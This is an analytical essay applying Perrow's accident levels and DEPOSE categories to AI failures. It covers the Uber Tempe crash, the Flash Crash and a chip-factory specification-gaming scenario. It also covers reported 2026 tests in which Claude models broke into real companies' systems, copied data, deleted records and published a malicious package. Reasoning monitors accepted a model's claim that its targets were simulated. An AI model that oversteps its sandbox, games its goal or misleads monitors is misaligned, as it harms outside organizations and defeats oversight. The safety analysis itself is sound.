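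The categories overlap. Davis-Besse in 1977 was both an incident in Perrow's sense and a near miss, as Three Mile Island later showed. The sociologist Ron Westrum calls this kind of event a "dress rehearsal". A 1997 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Deer Park, Texas, had similar precursors. The drive shaft blew out of a valve and released flammable gas, which exploded, causing extensive damage but no deaths. Cooke reports that the same kind of valve had failed in a similar way several times before, at this plant and at other Shell sites, and that the company had not adequately shared the lessons.

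A study by Wolf (2001), which Cooke summarizes, suggests that injuries are a poor measure of how often systems fail. Wolf scored the complexity of 36 oil refineries by counting their processes, the connections between them and the states each could be in. The more complex refineries tended to spill hazardous materials more often, as Perrow's theory would predict. Complexity did not correlate significantly with the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses, so someone with only the injury records would have missed much of this pattern. The complex refineries with many spills did have more injuries, however. The data are also uneven, because some of the simpler refineries reported no spills and supplied no injury figures. In addition, a spill is not always an accident in Perrow's sense.

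Frosch, in *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure*, goes further and argues that any occurrence may be a precursor. He models a machine as a branching network in which each node has *z* links and each link fails with probability *p*. A chain of failures that reaches a node can continue along *z* − 1 other links, so it can spread without limit only if *p* is greater than 1/(*z* − 1). With three links at each node, the threshold is one half. Near the threshold, chains of every length occur, but short ones are far more common than long ones.

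This model has no natural break between an incident and an accident, because all the links are alike and the network leaves out engineered safety features. But it gives a reason to record small failures, since a rise in short chains can be a sign that a system is approaching the threshold before a long one occurs.

Cooke wants organizations to encourage more reports, but he warns that too low a threshold can overwhelm the people who investigate them. A regulator can set different thresholds for different kinds of report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and near-miss reporting as separate design choices. California could therefore keep its high threshold for compulsory reports and invite developers to report near misses voluntarily. The state's law already encourages voluntary reports about models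 below the frontier, but only for events that meet its definition of a critical safety incident.

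## Applying Perrow's levels to AI failures

AI researchers often cite Perrow, but mainly for his argument that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Of the frameworks they have built on his work, only one mentions parts, units and subsystems, and it does not use them to classify failures.

### What AI researchers take from Perrow

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, quote Perrow's warning that one could "argue interminably over the dividing line between part, unit, and subsystem". They respond by asking analysts to repeat the classification with the line in different places. In a chemical plant, for example, the target, meaning the thing that an AI controls, could be an electrical signal, a valve, the flow through the valve or the reaction downstream. Each choice of target draws attention to different consequences.

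Their schema then scores each target's risk of a system accident from its coupling and complexity. It uses the energy in the system and the gap between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it to estimate the likely damage and the class of victim, on Perrow's scale from operators to future generations. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, gets the worst score for system accident risk but a low one for damage. The scores are estimates of danger made before anything goes wrong, whereas Perrow's levels describe how far a failure spread.

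*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) uses only Perrow's idea of a normal accident. It catalogues risks from general-purpose AI and separates isolated failures, where the harm matches the fault, from system or "normal" failures, where the harm does not match the fault or comes from interactions between components. One of its examples of a system failure is the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief stock market collapse that trading algorithms helped cause, even though each was working as intended.

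Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used 48 reports on a fatal crash of an Uber test car to build SOTEC, a framework of structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural sources of risk. Perrow's complexity and coupling come under the structural heading. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, place AI on Perrow's chart of industries and add two properties: how easily people can obtain a system, and how incomplete its abilities are. They judged that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems linked models together. That judgement has dated quickly, since systems now often combine several AI agents.

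The CSET policy brief *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) sorts failures into those of robustness (unusual inputs cause a malfunction), specification (the system pursues something slightly different from what people wanted) and assurance (people cannot adequately monitor or control the system). It mentions Perrow only in two endnotes, as the inspiration for a fictional tanker accident and as a general reference on complexity. A trade-press commentary, OODA Loop's *"AI Accidents" framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021), set Perrow's four levels beside the brief's three categories, so its readers could easily assume that the brief had used them.

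Newer AI safety documents define the terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines accidents as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) avoids the word "accident" because it also covers deliberate misuse, and reserves "incident" for an unplanned event that results in a loss. Many of Perrow's accidents would therefore be incidents under that definition.

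### An illustrative mapping

Nothing prevents an analyst from applying the four levels to AI directly. The mapping below is only an illustration, and other divisions are possible.

| Level | Nuclear plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Part | A valve | One model output or tool call (an instruction to another program) |
| Unit | A steam generator | The model with its filters |
| Subsystem | The secondary cooling system | The agent with its permissions and monitoring |
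| System | The plant | The deployed service with its staff |

If a model produces a dangerous command and a filter blocks it, the failure stays within a unit and is an incident in Perrow's sense. If the filter lets the command through and the agent has permission to carry it out, the failure has reached the subsystem. It becomes an accident if it damages more than one unit and disrupts the service. This puts the boundary between incidents and accidents roughly where Perrow intended, because permissions and monitoring are the main barriers outside the model.

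The mapping fits badly in two places. One is the model, which is very large for a unit. Bianchi and colleagues point out that older translation software worked in separate steps, with checks between them that could stop an error, whereas a single neural network now does the whole job. Because the model has no such internal barriers, an analyst cannot say how far a failure spread inside it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, similarly warn that treating a large model as one component hides the many components, inputs and human decisions that went into it. Testing the model also reveals a limited amount about the levels above it. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system from one part examined in isolation.

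The word "damage" is also a problem, because software that fails is usually intact afterwards and will behave the same way when run again. To use Perrow's definition, an analyst has to count software as damaged when it does not do its job. That is a looser standard than the one for Three Mile Island, where the loss of cooling alone did not count as damage, so comparisons between AI and industrial failures on this scale are rough.

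### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. A human operator sat in it to take over if the software failed. The table gives the National Transportation Safety Board's timings, as Macrae reports them, and the level the failure had reached at each point under the mapping above.

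| Time | What happened | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detected Herzberg, then switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" | Part: a wrong label |
| 1.5 seconds before | It labelled her "other" and treated her as a stationary object in the car's lane | Units: perception and path prediction |
| 1.2 seconds before | It labelled her a bicycle and identified an emergency, but a built-in delay held back any response for one second | Subsystem: the self-driving system and its safeguards |
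| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded, but the software did not apply emergency braking | Subsystem |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked | System: the test drive had ended in a death |

The labeling error affected the rest of the system because of how the software predicted movement. Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it could no longer use her earlier positions, and it had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian in the road might be trying to cross. Uber had added the one-second delay to reduce hard braking for false alarms. It had also designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was imminent, because it assumed the operator would step in. Police calculated that Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet.

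If the system is Uber's test operation on public roads, the collision that killed Herzberg was an accident by Perrow's definition, because several units failed and the drive ended. If the system is only the car, the classification depends on how the collision affected the car, and Herzberg's death has no bearing on it.

It is harder to decide whether the crash was also a system accident. Macrae describes linked failures that cascaded through the software, and the loss of the movement record looks like an interaction that the designers had missed. But Uber had deliberately left out most of the missing barriers. The one-second delay, the limit on emergency braking and the decision to turn off Volvo's emergency braking all relied on the operator as the last protection, and five months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators from two to one. Anyone who had listed these choices together could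 have foreseen what would happen if the operator looked away. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and operators regularly met pedestrians crossing in unexpected places. The crash therefore looks more like a component failure accident, and it supports Kroll and colleagues' claim that organizations usually knew about the hazards behind their disasters.

### The Claude cybersecurity tests

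In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its Claude models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers all four cases, which took place over seven test runs.

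In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said that it had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could search. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and the models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. One, Claude Opus 4.7, broke into a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then reached a security company's database. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, noticed at the time.

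If the system is the test, made up of the model, the fictional network, the instructions and the monitoring, then its output is a measurement of what the model can do. The open connection was a fault in one unit, and the runs continued for 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even if the model's conduct counts as the failure of a second unit, it did not stop the test from running, so this was an incident in Perrow's sense. An analyst who counts only a valid measurement as output might disagree. Anthropic did halt all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, but as a precaution, much as the reactor at North Anna shut itself down.

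If the system includes the organizations on the other side of the connection, the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases look like accidents. The failures passed the barrier around the test and reached several companies' computers, where deleted records and stolen credentials affected more than one unit and called for prompt repairs. This classification is weakest on the condition about output, because Anthropic does not report that any of the companies had to interrupt its service. A third case is closer to an incident, because an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real.

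The wider boundary is better. The test needed isolation mainly to protect the outside world, and an analyst who draws the boundary around the test will never count harm done outside it when the isolation fails.

DEPOSE, Perrow's list of the kinds of component that can fail, gives the following picture of the two cases.

| Kind of component | Tempe | Claude tests |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The software lost an object's movement record when it changed the label | The instructions set no limits on targets, and a fictional company shared a real one's name |
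| Equipment | Volvo's emergency braking did not work while the self-driving system was on | A misconfigured test environment had an open internet connection |
| Procedures | Uber did not monitor whether operators were paying attention | Neither company checked the connections carefully enough or watched the runs live |
| Operators | The operator was often looking down and braked too late | The model misread the evidence and carried on, if a model can be an operator |
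| Supplies and materials | No clear example | No clear example |
| Environment | A pedestrian crossed at night, in a state with little regulation of test cars | Real systems were within reach, and some installed new software automatically |

It is uncertain how to classify the model's own conduct. In July, Anthropic described the events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, which in Perrow's terms attributes them mostly to equipment and procedures. By September it had changed its view. It reran the Mythos 5 case from several points with altered evidence, and found that clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, faults that investigators normally find in operators.

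Neither "equipment" nor "operator" quite describes the model. Calling it equipment leaves out the choices it made over many hours, including the research model's choice to stop. Calling it an operator suggests a verdict of operator error, which Perrow rejected at Three Mile Island, even though Anthropic itself believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) has a better scheme, which divides causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. It treats the agent's errors as the causes closest to the event, and as results of the other two factors.

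### One flaw in every copy

Perrow's levels suit a failure that starts in one place and spreads. But copies of a model can fail at the same time because they share a flaw. Arnold and Toner imagine a driverless taxi maker that sends a face-detection update to its whole fleet. The taxis start braking for a singer's face on bus advertisements, causing thousands of collisions. The failure does not pass from one taxi to the next, so no barrier between them could have stopped it.

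If the system is one taxi, each collision is a separate event, and many would be incidents in Perrow's sense. If the system is the fleet, the collisions form one large accident, because thousands of units have failed at once and the service is in chaos. The fleet is the more useful boundary because the taxis are connected by the channel the company uses to send updates. A safety feature could be added to that channel, for example by sending each update to a few cars first. That is harder when anyone can download a model, since no single company controls all the copies. Bianchi and colleagues made a similar argument when they added availability to Perrow's framework, saying that the points of failure are scattered around the world.

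A shared flaw also weakens the usual defence of adding a backup. Two independent models that each miss a hazard once in a thousand times will both miss it once in a million, but two copies with the same blind spot will both miss it once in a thousand. In a small example from the Claude tests, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. In each run it recognized at some point that the company was real, but this did not lead it to stop. Anthropic counts the four runs as one incident.

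### Harm from a system that works as designed

Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson that many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended. Some of these accidents fit Perrow's scheme better than others.

The Flash Crash fits Perrow's levels fairly well. If the system is the stock market, its output is orderly trading, and the crash disrupted that output across many units. The failure appears only at the level of the whole system. The levels do not fit another case that Kroll and colleagues discuss, an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Because Black patients spent less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, it underestimated their needs. Like the routine pollution that Perrow excluded, this harm was neither an incident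 nor an accident in his sense, because no unit broke and the output never stopped.

Gipiškis and colleagues miss this difference when they list the Flash Crash and political polarization together as "normal" failures. Recommendation algorithms may well have made societies more polarized by showing people whatever held their attention, but polarization is a gradual change with no moment when a system stopped working.

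An organization can also have a disaster while following its own rules. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Before the launch, engineers had recorded erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, and each flight that survived the erosion made the next one easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern at AI companies, where a release that causes no catastrophe becomes the baseline for a more capable one. Their evidence is an analogy with three well-documented disasters, and they acknowledge that it shows how such drift works but not how often it ends badly.

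Each eroded seal was an incident, Perrow's lower category, because the damage stayed within one part and the flight was completed. A company that files such events as minor may come to treat a long list of them as proof that its barriers work. It would do better to record which barrier stopped each failure and by what margin.

### A goal nobody intended

Writers on AI disagree about whether a model that pursues the wrong goal has had an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from "misalignment", a term it reserves for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. Arnold and Toner count some cases of unintended goals as accidents, under the heading of specification. In one of their fictional scenarios, managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the six machines that make the chips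 by overheating them, so that the packaging line never starts and can't have an outage.

By Perrow's levels, this is an accident whatever the cause, because six expensive machines are ruined and production ends. DEPOSE is less helpful because the fault lies in the goal, which is hard to assign to any one component. The machines had a hidden mechanical flaw, but the software did exactly what its instructions rewarded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes the same difficulty with a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training. The function is part of the system, but the goal it encodes comes from the task.

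A model with an unintended goal may look for ways around the barriers. The barriers then no longer fail independently, because the model chooses its actions according to which barriers are weak. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore recommend treating more capable systems like weak human adversaries, which is closer to computer security than to accident prevention.

Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond the assigned tasks. However, its follow-up tests showed that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's statement that its targets were simulated. The monitors' failure would have followed from the model's, so an analyst who counted the two as independent would overstate how much had to go wrong.
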